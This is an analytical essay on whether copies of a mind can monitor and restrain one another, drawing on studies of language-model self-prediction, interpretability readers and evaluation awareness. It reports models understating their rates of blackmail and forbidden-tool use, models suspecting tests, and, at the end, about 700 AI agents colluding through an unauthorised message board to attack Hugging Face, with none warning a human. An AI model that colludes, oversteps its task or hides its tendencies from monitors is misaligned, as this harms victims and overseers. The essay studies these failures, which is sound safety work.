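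The trained version of the test has since produced a null result. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that finds odd behaviour in a model's ordinary responses and edits the prompt to see what causes it. In one case, a model misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the pipeline renamed the function's two parameters. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour, and also trained each on the other's data. The model trained on another model's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own.

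*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models could detect changes made to their own internal activity. A language model represents concepts as patterns of activity in its network. Lindsey recorded the pattern for a word such as "dust", added it to a model's activity during an unrelated exchange, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, before the word had appeared in its answer. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. An observer reading the same text could not have detected the injection, because the text contained no clue to it.

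Lindsey stresses that failures remain the norm and that the mechanism may be narrow. The experiment also concerns only a mind's current state, which limits what it shows about copies. Copy four might notice a temptation of her own as it arises, but this wouldn't tell her what state copy seven is in today. Unless she can read that state directly, she needs to know what she tends to do in situations she isn't in to predict what copy seven will do.

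The positive results mostly concern what the model is doing or has just done. This includes injected concepts and explanations of a fresh decision. The properties of a single next response, which Binder and colleagues studied, are a close case. The pattern is suggestive but doesn't explain every result, since Karvonen and colleagues also asked about single responses and found no advantage. Their models were small, though, and privileged access may require larger ones.

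### Nine kinds of behaviour

The most thorough test of whether models know their own tendencies is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026). It measured how models behave in nine evaluations, then asked them to predict the results. The behaviours included giving way when a user insists on a wrong answer, lying under pressure, choosing a forbidden tool, breaking an airline's booking rules when a customer demands it, and blackmail. It tested six small or mid-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). The leading models were each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, making twelve entries in total.

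Each evaluation covers a range of situations. In the evaluation on giving way, each situation is a school or university subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject when the user pushes back. The model predicts its rate for each subject, and the score is the correlation r between the predicted and measured rates. A model can therefore score well by predicting which subjects it gives way in more often, even if all its predicted rates are too low. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern, and 0 would mean no relation.

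Blandfort and Pawar varied how much the predictor knew and whom the question was about.

| Information given | Model about itself | Same question about AI agents in general | Outside analyst | Other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | | +0.10 |
| The model's record in other situations | +0.19 | | +0.28 | |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | | +0.35 |

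Models predicted their own behaviour better when given more information, but asking them specifically about themselves did not help. With only a description, a model's prediction of its own behaviour was almost worthless. When the model saw the exact items, its prediction scored +0.24. Its prediction for "capable AI agents in general" scored +0.28, a difference small enough to be chance. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves scored +0.35, so it fitted the target model better than the model's own prediction did.

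That last comparison favours the group somewhat, because averaging several forecasts reduces noise. A fairer one compares each model's answers separately with its own behaviour and with the behaviour of the others. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with the others'. They evidently reflected general ideas about how AI assistants behave and hardly any knowledge specific to the model answering.

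The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, read the target model's record and was told whose it was. It scored +0.28, while the target model scored +0.19 reading the same record. To check whether Claude Sonnet 4 was simply a better reader, Blandfort and Pawar had six models each read all six records, including their own. The models scored +0.24 on their own records and +0.25 on the others', so they gained nothing from reading their own.

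A null result would mean little if the models all behaved alike, because there would be nothing individual to know. They did behave almost alike on the test of factual knowledge, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. But the figure was about 97% on the evaluation with the airline's rules, and models did not predict themselves well there either (+0.11 with the exact items). Those items showed only the opening of a long exchange, though, and the rest would be hard to predict even with perfect self-knowledge.

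One finding gives some reason to think projection could work between copies. When a model predicted how a named rival would do on factual questions, its predictions matched its own performance (+0.28) better than the rival's (+0.21). Apparently it had difficulties of its own while working through a question and attributed them to the rival. That is a mistake when the models differ, but it would help one copy predict another, because copies have the same difficulties. The predicting copy also wouldn't need a self-image, because it would be reacting to the case rather than describing itself. However, the effect came from the data on which Blandfort and Pawar tuned their methods, and the related advantage on these factual questions almost disappeared in the final test.

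### Flattery and denial

Models consistently gave more favourable answers when the question asked about "you" rather than AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is bad, they estimated their own rate as 15 percentage points lower than the general rate when given only a description, and 9 points lower when given the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rate as higher. Students made the same kind of error when predicting their own charity towards strangers.

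In the evaluation with the forbidden tool, every model answered that it would never use the tool in any situation, so the answers did not show which situations were risky. On average, they understated the true rate by 42 percentage points. Predictions were less accurate when the question named the misconduct. In a test of whether models would pick answers they believed wrong to earn more points, one Gemini model's average prediction was 75% when the question was vague and 0% when it described the behaviour plainly. In the scenarios about blackmail, leaking secrets and letting a person die, models predicted rates close to zero even when shown the whole scenario, although some of the real rates reached 85%.

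A copy's bias is easiest to correct when it lowers every figure in the same proportion, as with the forecaster whose figures were too low by half. A flat denial such as "I would never steal", which is probably what an honest accountant would most naturally believe, leaves nothing to correct. Copy four would do better to ask which of two offices would tempt her more. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models to make this kind of comparison, still with only a description of each situation, the score rose from +0.04 to +0.22. The outsider can also use this method by asking any copy to rank the offices.

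Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their checks cannot fully establish whether the models were ignorant or deliberately misreported what they knew. They tried a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which respondents report how many items on a list apply to them without admitting to any particular one, but it did not help. The difference matters for a lineage because the threat of a fine can overcome only a model's reluctance to report what it knows.

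### From self-prediction to k

Copy four's projection can hardly be better than copy seven's own prediction of herself. So if minds predict themselves no better than an outsider with the same information does, projection gives copies no advantage in k. Any advantage would have to come from better information, which copies may still have.

To see how much the scores matter, suppose a monitor can check a fifth of a large number of offices. If risks and forecasts both roughly follow a bell curve, the fifth with the highest forecast risk has an average risk 1.4 × r standard deviations above the mean. Suppose also that the average risk of theft is 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Checking offices at random would cover 20% of thefts. A forecaster with r = 0.24, the score for a model predicting itself from the exact items, would cover 23.4%, and one with r = 0.28, the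 score for the question about AI agents in general, would cover 23.9%.

The best predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's study was the average measured behaviour of the other models in each situation. It didn't require asking anybody, and it reached r = 0.53, which would cover 27.4% of thefts. An auditor's equivalent is a file on what other accountants did in similar offices. Where such files exist, they are likely to predict better than a copy's imagination. If the files are thin, the results suggest that a thoughtful outsider who knew as much about the office would predict roughly as well as the copy.

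Averages across different models fail to predict a model's behaviour when that behaviour is highly individual. On the airline evaluation, the averaged behaviour of the other models scored −0.09. In such a case, the obvious alternative is to consult the behaviour of another copy. If copy two once faced an unreconciled account and moved money, that is good evidence about what copy seven would do. But this is evidence from conduct, so an auditor who learns of it can draw the same conclusion.

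Another way to predict a model's behaviour is to stage the situation. Blandfort and Pawar had one model write practice scenarios from a description, then observed the target model in them. Across the nine evaluations, behaviour in the practice scenarios predicted real behaviour weakly, at +0.14. On blackmail and the other extreme scenarios it reached +0.56, compared with +0.19 for asking the model. When the writing model saw the original material, the score on those scenarios fell to +0.27, because its imitations copied the format but not the pressure that had produced the misconduct. A regulator with the right to start a fresh copy could run such tests without help from the rest of the lineage.

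### Why emulated people might do better

All this evidence comes from language models, and an emulated accountant would have learned about herself differently. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models get their self-descriptions from text about AI assistants, and that nothing in their training rewards them for keeping track of their own habits. A person observes her own behavior for decades, and her friends and creditors correct her when her account of herself is too flattering. The 2006 experiments suggest that people retain some of what they learn this way.

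Training might also give models self-knowledge they lack. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on their measured tendency to agree with statements, and all four became much better at predicting it. For a DeepSeek model, the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour rose from −0.17 to +0.72. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviour, and the training changed how the models behaved. A Llama model changed the most, so its predictions partly described its behaviour before training.

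That side effect is less of a problem for a lineage than for a model that is supposed to describe itself. If only copy four studies the records of all ten copies' actions, and becomes more careful as a result, her new understanding may fit the untrained copy seven better than it fits her. It is unclear whether she would learn more from the records than an auditor would. Binder and colleagues' results suggest that she might, at least for simple behaviour, while Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that she would not.

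Memory gives an emulated copy a firmer advantage. A language model doesn't ordinarily remember its past conversations, so the experimenters had to show each model its own record. The accountant remembers her own past. Suppose that at nineteen she took $40 from a charity tin, meant to put it back and never did, and nobody found out. All ten copies remember it, but no auditor has a record of it. Copy four can learn more from that memory about what copy seven might do with an unreconciled account than from her general opinion of her own honesty. An auditor could learn just as much from it, but only if one of the copies disclosed it.

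## Access to a copy's internal states, for insiders and for outsiders

Copy four remembers the story of the charity tin, so she doesn't have to look for it. A monitor might have four kinds of access to copy seven's mind: memories from before the fork, logs of what copy seven has done and seen since, test runs of a saved state, and direct reading of her mind while it runs. Only the memories come automatically with being a copy. The others require a file or a connection, which a regulator could also have.

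### Shared memories and later logs

Copy four knows from shared memories about debts, grudges, the passwords copy seven tends to choose and the tricks she learned as a trainee for making a ledger balance. Copy four doesn't have to do anything to obtain these memories. But they contain nothing about copy seven's client or the past month, and because all ten copies have the same ones, nobody can use them to tell copy seven from copy eight.

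They are also hard to keep secret, because any of the ten can give an auditor a saved state of herself from the day of the fork, and the other nine can't take the information back. Hanson suggests a related use of close copies in *Rules*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*. If someone has erased a mind, legal authorities could learn its wishes by asking very close copies that are still living.

A log might contain copy seven's messages and bank transfers, or a recording of everything she saw and heard. It records which copy was in which situation, information that projection lacks. The main drawback is the time it takes to review. If copy four watched a full recording at normal speed, she would need a day for each of copy seven's days and have no time left for her own client. Copy seven's client may also object, since the log contains the client's business secrets and copy four may work for a competitor.

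Being a copy helps a little with interpretation. If the accountant used to tell her husband she was "at the harbour office" when she was at the casino, copy four will recognise the phrase in copy seven's diary. But copy four could explain the phrase to an auditor in one sentence.

A log of what a model has read can be as informative as access to its internal states. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested tools that read a language model's internal activity. They used questions about things the model had just read about, such as the currency of a country named in the text. A reader with access to a Llama model's internal activity answered 64% correctly on average, as did the same model when given only the text. With a Ministral model, the text alone gave better results, at 68% compared with 61%. Singh, Linzen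 and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, similarly found that simple classifiers given only the input could match predictions that models had supposedly based on their own internal states.

Anybody could work out the answers to those questions from the text, unlike a secret intention. Still, much of what a monitor needs to know can be worked out from a written record. A log can show whether copy seven has found the unreconciled account, and an auditor can read the log as easily as copy four can.

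### Test runs of a saved state

A monitor who wants to know what copy seven would do, and not just what she has done, could start another copy of her and test it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes this as a way to produce emulations with trusted motives. Testers could put some copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observe their software directly. Because every copy started from one saved file begins with the same motives and loyalties, what the testers learn about the loyalties of these copies should also hold for the others, at least when they start.

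For the accountants, this could mean loading copy seven's state from last Friday, telling her that the bookkeeper has left, and watching what she does with the account. This is better evidence than copy four imagining what copy seven would do, because copy four hasn't lived copy seven's life since the fork and may not know about any card losses she has kept to herself. The saved state includes all of this. Testers also see how copy seven acts, so they don't have to rely on her description of herself, which might be flattering. And they can start the same state again with one thing changed, such as the size of the debt or the need for a second signature, which they couldn't do with a merely similar mind.

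Detecting rare wrongs takes many runs, however. To be 95% confident that copy seven's chance of stealing in this situation is below 2%, the testers need about 150 runs without a theft, because a copy with a 2% chance would get through 149 runs without stealing just under 5% of the time (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049). The runs also have to differ in small ways, such as the order of events, because a deterministic program started twice from the same file in the same surroundings does the same thing both times. At one day per run, clearing one copy for one kind of situation takes about five months of a mind's time. Emulations could run much faster than people, so this might take only a few calendar days, but someone has to pay for the computing.

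The result also goes out of date. If copy seven loses $8,000 on Saturday, Friday's test can't show whether the loss changed her. Saving her state more often would help, and a method for describing what has changed might too. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this for language models, describing in words how a retrained model's internal activity differs from the original's.

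Another difficulty is that the test copy may realise the situation is staged. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates the internal activity of its Claude models into English. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the translations showed signs that it suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of coding problems and below 1% in real conversations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) warn that these percentages are useful for comparing situations but do not measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like ordinary use, signs of suspicion became less frequent or stayed the same.

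Testers could look for such suspicion and discard the runs where they find it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a reader built from a copy of the base model to judge whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. The options are presented in both orders, because the reader may favour the one it saw last. The accountant would be more likely than most subjects to suspect a test, since she would remember that her lineage runs them. But if she can't distinguish a staged account from a real one, she has a reason to leave both alone.

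The test copies also have their own interests. Shulman mainly discusses what he calls superorganisms, groups of emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. They would accept deletion when their task was over, but he notes that self-concerned individuals "would prefer to escape". An accountant who wakes up in a test and expects to be deleted afterwards may hide what she thinks, bargain, or give whatever answer seems likely to keep her running. If the testers delete each copy after use, 150 clean runs would end the lives of 150 people who remember her marriage, which could easily be a worse wrong than the theft.

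Copy four might design a better test than a stranger would, because she knows what kind of opportunity would tempt her. But a stranger with the file could run a copy from the saved state and ask that copy to write the script for the next run.

### Reading a mind while it runs

Direct reading could reveal something that the other kinds of access miss, such as that copy seven is currently working out how to hide a transfer. Asking her would work only if she answered honestly. Being a copy doesn't let copy four do this reading herself, since she can't perceive copy seven's neurons any more than her own. But she might help a technician interpret copy seven's neural activity. Their emulated brains have the same layout at the fork, so if the technician records which neurons are active when copy four thinks about the debt, the same pattern in copy seven probably has the same meaning.

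Experiments with language models can test this idea. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, discusses the hypothesis that privileged access gives a model an advantage in interpreting itself. In the usual experiment, researchers train one model, the reader, to describe the activations of a target model. Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. If the reader starts as a copy of the target, this resembles copy four reading copy seven.

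Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several reader models to describe what kinds of text, such as "city names", trigger a given pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. One score, from 0 to 100, rates how closely a description matches a reference description. The other score, used for whole internal states, which the readers had not been trained on, is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the activity a description predicts and the activity that occurs.

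| Reader of Llama-3.1-8B | Match with reference | Prediction of activity |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Its instruction-trained version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, much larger | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after alignment | 74.1 | 33.8 |

A copy reads the target's internal states far better than a stranger does, but hardly better than a close relative. Song and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared models' answers about grammar. The much larger Llama model did worst, so greater ability did not make up for a different internal layout. When the researchers first trained a simple mapping from the target's activations to the larger model's (last row), it closed more than half of the gap in predicting activity.

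Two further tasks bear more closely on why a mind acted as it did. Readers had to predict how Qwen3-8B's answers would change if the experimenters replaced part of its internal activity, or if they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right in 64% of cases on the first task and 83% on the second. A Llama reader with the same training scored 54% and 58%, and an untrained copy of Qwen scored only 5% and 9%. Being a copy helped very little until experimenters with full access to the target had trained the reader on thousands of worked examples.

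Results for outsiders vary widely. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a Ministral model to read Llama's activations, it answered about 8% of their questions correctly, compared with 64% for a Llama reader. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports much better results with an adapter, a small network that translates one model's activations into a form another model can use. A small Qwen model with an adapter read Llama almost as well as Llama read itself, scoring 0.369 compared with 0.379 on a measure of similarity in meaning. Training the small outside reader also took less than half the computing time of training a larger model to read itself. These tests used passages of at most 64 tokens (roughly 50 words) and asked about their content, which is much easier than finding a concealed plan.

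Outsiders therefore seem to be at a disadvantage largely because they have to translate a copy's internal states. Each adapter works for only one layer of one model, so an outsider would presumably need at least ten adapters to read ten unrelated people. Ten recent copies might need only one between them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) offers some support, because its readers could extract information from retrained models even though they had never been trained on activations from such models. Shared structure makes a lineage easier to read for regulators as well as for its own members.

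A copy reading another copy's internal states can still project her own onto them. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found that when a reader knew something the target did not, it often answered from its own knowledge and presented the result as a reading. Copy four might likewise mistake her own reaction to the unguarded account for copy seven's, and the mistake would look like observation. Because the copies are so alike, she would usually be right, so nobody would notice the problem until copy seven had changed in some way that mattered. Readers can also have blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes readers that fail to report particular concepts even when the activations contain them.

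Reading a model's internal states is still unreliable, even when the reader starts as a copy of that model. Anthropic tried its translation tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 it had trained to have a hidden motive. An AI auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in under 3% without it. Training records were again more useful than the tool. When the auditor could search only the early training records, it often found the incriminating documents almost at once, and the tool added nothing.

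The tool sometimes invents details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests why details are a problem. The training rewards descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct the original activation. A score based on this kind of reconstruction matched descriptions to the right activation out of 40 in 95% of trials. But when a true description was compared with a fluent one containing false claims, the true one scored higher in only 56% to 64% of comparisons. A reading that copy seven is thinking about moving her client's money to her own account may therefore be right about the money and wrong about the transfer. The correct part would not be evidence of theft, because an honest accountant also thinks about her client's money. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating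 and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims but also found that prolonged training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

### When an outsider has the same file

The auditor in Anthropic's experiment was an outsider, since it was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the target was a Haiku model. But the reader it used had started as a copy of the target, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain. The developer had the target's file, so it could make a copy and benefit from its similarity to the target without belonging to the lineage.

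The main objection to basing an insider monitoring advantage on access is that if copy four can inspect copy seven's state, so can a regulator, a host company or a developer with the same file. Any of them can ask a saved state about the charity tin, stage the tests and train a reader from copy seven's own mind, without anyone having to be liable.

Shulman's own monitoring plan relies on outsiders in this way. He imagines governments staffed by different lineages that don't trust each other but want to enforce a treaty. Joint teams, with copies from every lineage in the coalition, would observe and test everybody, so no lineage would have to rely on another to police itself. Each team member could raise an alarm independently, and the teams could send only short public messages, so that nobody could hide a code in them.

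Many people would find inspection by the police intolerable even if it worked. Hanson's answer is to use a spur, a short-lived copy made for one task. The police would copy an officer and isolate the copy with somebody's private data, which could include copy seven's logs and saved state. The spur could examine everything in detail. If it found no violation of the law, it would end, and outsiders would learn only that it had found none. Hanson also suggests that courts could use archived copies from just before a key event to infer what someone knew and intended at the time.

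In one respect, a spur is less intrusive than a member of the lineage. Copy four would remember what she saw in copy seven's mind, and the two may have to deal with each other for years, whereas the spur's memories end with it. (Lineages could use spurs of their own, but then the insiders' method would be the same as the outsiders'.)

Mistakes would weaken this protection. Suppose spurs inspect 1,000 accountants, 20 of whom are stealing, and they detect 80% of the thieves and wrongly accuse 1% of the innocent. About ten of their roughly 26 alarms would concern innocent people, whose private affairs might then come out in an investigation. The protection also depends on how much the law forbids, because a spur that reports only violations can still expose a great deal if the law is broad.

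The cost of inspection may not keep outsiders at a disadvantage for long. If 2% of accountants each steal $90,000 in a year, the expected loss is $1,800 per accountant. An annual inspection that caught 80% of thefts in time to recover the money would save an average of $1,440 per accountant, so a regulator could justify spending up to that amount per inspection, leaving aside the harm from false alarms.

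### How the law could preserve an insider's edge

Someone who is able to read a copy's mind may not be legally allowed to. Duke Law Podcast's *The Battle for Your Brain* reports that the law professor Nita Farahany calls for a human right to cognitive liberty, in response to devices that can already reveal some of what happens in people's brains. If a legislature gave emulations such a right, the police could not inspect copy seven's internal state without her consent, but the accountant might have agreed before the fork to let her copies inspect one another.

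Copy seven would have a good reason to treat copies differently from strangers. Copy four already knows everything up to the fork, so inspecting copy seven would show her only what has happened since, while a stranger would see a whole life. This part of the advantage comes from the nature of copies, and it is greatest just after the fork. It doesn't apply to later secrets, and copy seven might mind copy four finding out about a new lover much more than she would mind a stranger knowing.

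Secrecy and expense can limit access to a copy's internal states just as a legal right would. Anthropic says its tool is too expensive to run on every token of a long transcript. A lineage that owned its hardware could also refuse to let anyone else connect such a tool. A lineage that rents its computers has less control, because the host may be able to copy the internal states unless encryption or the law prevents it.

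Even if the copies' minds stay the same, these arrangements determine how willing the copies must be to act before they outperform an outsider who always acts and succeeds as often. Suppose privacy law limits the regulator's k to 30%, while the copies may inspect each other and notice 60% of wrongs. As before, the copies do better if they act on more than half of what they notice. If the law gives the regulator equal access and its k also rises to 60%, the copies would have to act on every wrong they notice just to match it. If client confidentiality keeps the copies out of each other's files but lets auditors in, so that the copies notice 20% and the auditors 30%, the copies would do worse than the auditors even if they acted on everything they noticed.

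A legislature that adopted lineage liability would therefore also decide how large an advantage insiders had over outsiders. It could create one by forbidding its police to read minds and then fining copies who failed to read each other's. Consent would not mean much under that rule. Copy seven's right to mental privacy would still protect her from the police, but if she refused an inspection by the other nine copies, each of them would risk a $10,000 fine that they had no way to prevent, and they would press her to agree.

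## Whether copies would restrain one another

Suppose copy four has learned that copy seven is probably taking her client's money. This knowledge protects the client only if copy four acts on it (w, in the product k × w × s) and the action works (s). A copy's willingness to act depends partly on what she is able to do.

### What one copy can do to another

Talking is the easiest method. Copy four can telephone copy seven, say what she suspects and remind her how the last debt ended. Copy four knows which arguments have worked on her in the past. If copies are better than outsiders at any method of restraint, it is probably this one, although copy seven knows all the old excuses too and may persuade copy four instead. The other methods depend more on outsiders.

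| Means | What copy four needs | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A way to reach copy seven | Nobody, unless a client or host blocks contact |
| Withholding shared money | A joint fund that needs several signatures | The bank that sets up the fund |
| Withholding credentials | Control of a shared password or licence | Whoever issued it |
| Reporting | Someone who will act on her word | The client, auditor or court |
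| Pausing | Control of copy seven's hardware | The host company |

The other copies may keep copy seven away from the casino by withholding shared money, but that does not protect the client's account. A shared password does not help either if the client gave copy seven a separate one.

Copy four's report on copy seven counts only if copy four has evidence. The law today restricts hearsay and statistical inferences about the members of a group, and Hanson's chapter *Rules* suggests that such restrictions partly serve to keep coalition politics out of legal decisions. "She must be stealing, because I would" is very close to a statistical inference about a group member. Copy four would need evidence specific to copy seven, such as a bank statement.

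Pausing has no good human equivalent. If the host stops copy seven's program at noon and restarts it a day later, she picks up mid-thought, with her experience intact, and has missed only the day. It is therefore reasonable to pause a copy on fairly weak evidence. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 accountants are stealing, and copies come to suspect 60% of the thieves and 5% of the honest accountants. They would suspect 12 thieves and 49 honest accountants, so about one suspicion in five would be right. If a day's pause costs the client $800 in delayed work, five pauses cost $4,000 and give clients time to check five accounts, one of which could otherwise lose $90,000. Dismissing copies on the same evidence would mean dismissing about four innocent accountants for every thief.

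It would be rash for a host to give every copy a pause button, though, because copy seven could use it on copy four, and a thief who knows she is suspected has the strongest reason to press first. The host might require two copies to agree, or end the pause as soon as the client has looked at the account. But a host that will pause copy seven at copy four's request could do the same for an auditor, so for everything except persuasion, copies would probably have about the same s as outsiders, or a lower one if the host trusts auditors more.

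### Reasons to step in

Copy four may simply think that stealing is wrong. All ten copies remember qualifying as an accountant and promising to look after other people's money, and nine of them may still take that promise seriously.

Copies also share a reputation. A client who reads that one copy has embezzled will wonder whether she can trust the copy in her own office. If each copy earns $100,000 a year and clients cut their fees by 5% for two years after a scandal, each innocent copy loses $10,000, as much as she would owe under lineage liability. The fee cut is then already a collective sanction. Suppose copies who worry only about reputation act on 30% of the wrongs they notice, and liability raises this to 50%. With k at 0.6 and s at 0.8, copies would stop 14.4% of wrongs without liability and 24% with it, so the rule adds 9.6 percentage points.

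Lending to groups of villagers offers a test of whether shared liability reduces default. *Group versus Individual Liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) reports two randomised trials with a bank in the Philippines. In one, the bank removed group liability from some existing borrowing groups. In the other, it offered group liability in some new areas and individual liability in others. Default was no higher where borrowers were liable only for themselves. Groups under both systems held regular meetings, so a borrower who failed to pay still had to face her neighbours, which may largely explain the result. The trials don't test the argument from detection, because a bank always knows who has missed a payment. But they suggest that where members already have social reasons to restrain each other, a shared penalty may change little.

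Members of a group can also restrain one another without any conflict of interest between them. Workers of the ant *Platythyrea punctata* can produce daughters from unfertilised eggs, so a colony can consist of clones. A worker in such a colony loses nothing genetically if her sister lays eggs in her place. Yet Hartmann and colleagues (2003), in *Worker Policing Without Genetic Conflicts in a Clonal Ant*, found that workers attack nestmates that start to reproduce when the colony already has an egg-layer, probably because too many egg-layers make the colony less efficient.

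The ants' policing protects their own colony, but copy seven's theft harms a client. A lineage might be strict with a copy who empties the shared savings account and lax with one who robs a stranger. Lineage liability is supposed to remove that difference by making the lineage pay for the stranger's loss.

### What it costs to accuse another copy

The fine has to outweigh copy four's reluctance to act against copy seven. Copy four remembers copy seven's wedding as her own, and because they share a debt, she may sympathize with copy seven's motive as well as feel loyal to her.

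Let p be the chance that her suspicion is right and F the amount she will owe if the theft goes ahead and the client discovers it. If the client is sure to discover it in the end, acting saves her on average

p × s × F

With p = 0.2, s = 0.8 and F = $10,000, this is $1,600. A copy will not report someone so close to her, and probably innocent, if she would give up more than $1,600 to avoid it. If she were certain of the other's guilt, the figure would rise to $8,000, so better evidence makes copies more willing to report as well as better informed.

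A telephone call might work only 30% of the time, which makes it worth $600 to her on the same evidence, but it requires only an awkward conversation. Liability of this size should therefore produce many private warnings and few reports. If the warning fails, copy seven knows she is suspected and can hide the theft better.

### How a shared penalty can buy silence

According to *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, few articles have analysed collective liability as a policy tool, and most of these praise its power to make group members monitor one another. In *The Case Against Collective Liability*, Dillbary (2021) argues that it can instead lead people who know the culprit to keep quiet, or even plot with others to lie. His examples include surgical teams that are jointly liable for a sponge left inside a patient, and families that lose their home because one member was involved with drugs.

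For the accountants, copy four's incentive to report the theft depends heavily on when she finds out. Under individual liability, reporting never costs her money. Under lineage liability, reporting after the money is gone costs her $10,000. If she stays silent and the client has only a 30% chance of discovering the theft, she expects to pay $3,000, so silence saves her $7,000 on average.

Suppose instead that copy seven has taken only part of the money, that a report would prevent any further loss, and that silence would let her take the full $90,000. If she has taken X so far, each of the nine innocent copies owes X/9 after a report. Silence costs each of them 0.3 × $10,000 on average, so reporting is cheaper only when X is below $27,000, the chance of discovery multiplied by the full loss. The rule therefore encourages reports early in a theft and discourages them later. The less likely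 outsiders are to discover the theft themselves, the sooner the rule discourages reports, even though those are the cases in which the authority most needs the copies' help.

A legislature could add a penalty for knowing about a theft and keeping quiet. If the money is gone and the chance of discovery is 30%, the penalty would have to exceed about $23,300 to make silence the worse choice, and twice that if courts could prove knowledge only half the time. But a copy who can be punished for what she knows has a reason not to look, so the penalty might raise w but lower k.

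Excusing whoever reports first avoids that problem. Suppose all nine innocent copies know that the money is gone. If one reports, she pays nothing and the other eight owe $11,250 each. If all of them keep quiet, each expects to pay $3,000. If they all race to report, they pay $10,000 each on average. Each copy does better by reporting, whatever the others do, but together they do better by keeping quiet. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

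Authorities that offer such deals rely on suspects distrusting each other, but copies may trust each other. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and Competition Between Twins*, had pairs of twins play a prisoner's dilemma and found that identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins did. In the accountants' case, cooperating means staying silent. A copy might also reason that the other eight will reach the same conclusion she does, so her choice is between everyone staying silent and everyone reporting. The twins' game involved no victim and no crime to conceal, so the result shows only that close similarity can go with greater trust. Hanson expects such trust to make lineages attractive units of liability, but it would also make them good at keeping secrets. *Rules* raises a related worry, that lineages may form more effective coalitions than families do today and that courts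 will need more insulation from them.

Copies who want to settle matters privately may also make the auditors' work harder. In the earlier example with independent catches, if concealment cut the share of thefts that auditors stopped from 24% to 12%, auditors and copies together would stop about 33% instead of 42%. That would halve the gain from involving the copies, to about 9 percentage points.

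Dillbary thinks some of these faults can be remedied in certain situations. For a lineage, one remedy would be to reduce the bill of any copy who reports early by more than she could expect to save by staying silent. If the chance of discovery is 30%, the reduction would have to be more than 70% of her share. The client would then have to bear some of the loss, or the other copies would have to pay more.

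### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of near-copies had an opportunity to restrain one another. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. About 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of these later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

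*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analyses the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' private reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

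When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the shared message board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One gave its reason for carrying on as "task impossible, peers doing it".

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part. Another worried about the ethics of restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines and avoided doing so, but kept using access it should not have had. Wijk and colleagues also found some other cases in which ethical concerns led to small changes. They do not give a full count of objectors, but at most 53 of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack, and there is no reason to assume they all did so on principle.

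No agent warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. According to the AI system that ran the search, the agents' usual reasons for not reporting were that it wasn't their task or that they saw no easy way to do it. Some agents instead raised their concerns on the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

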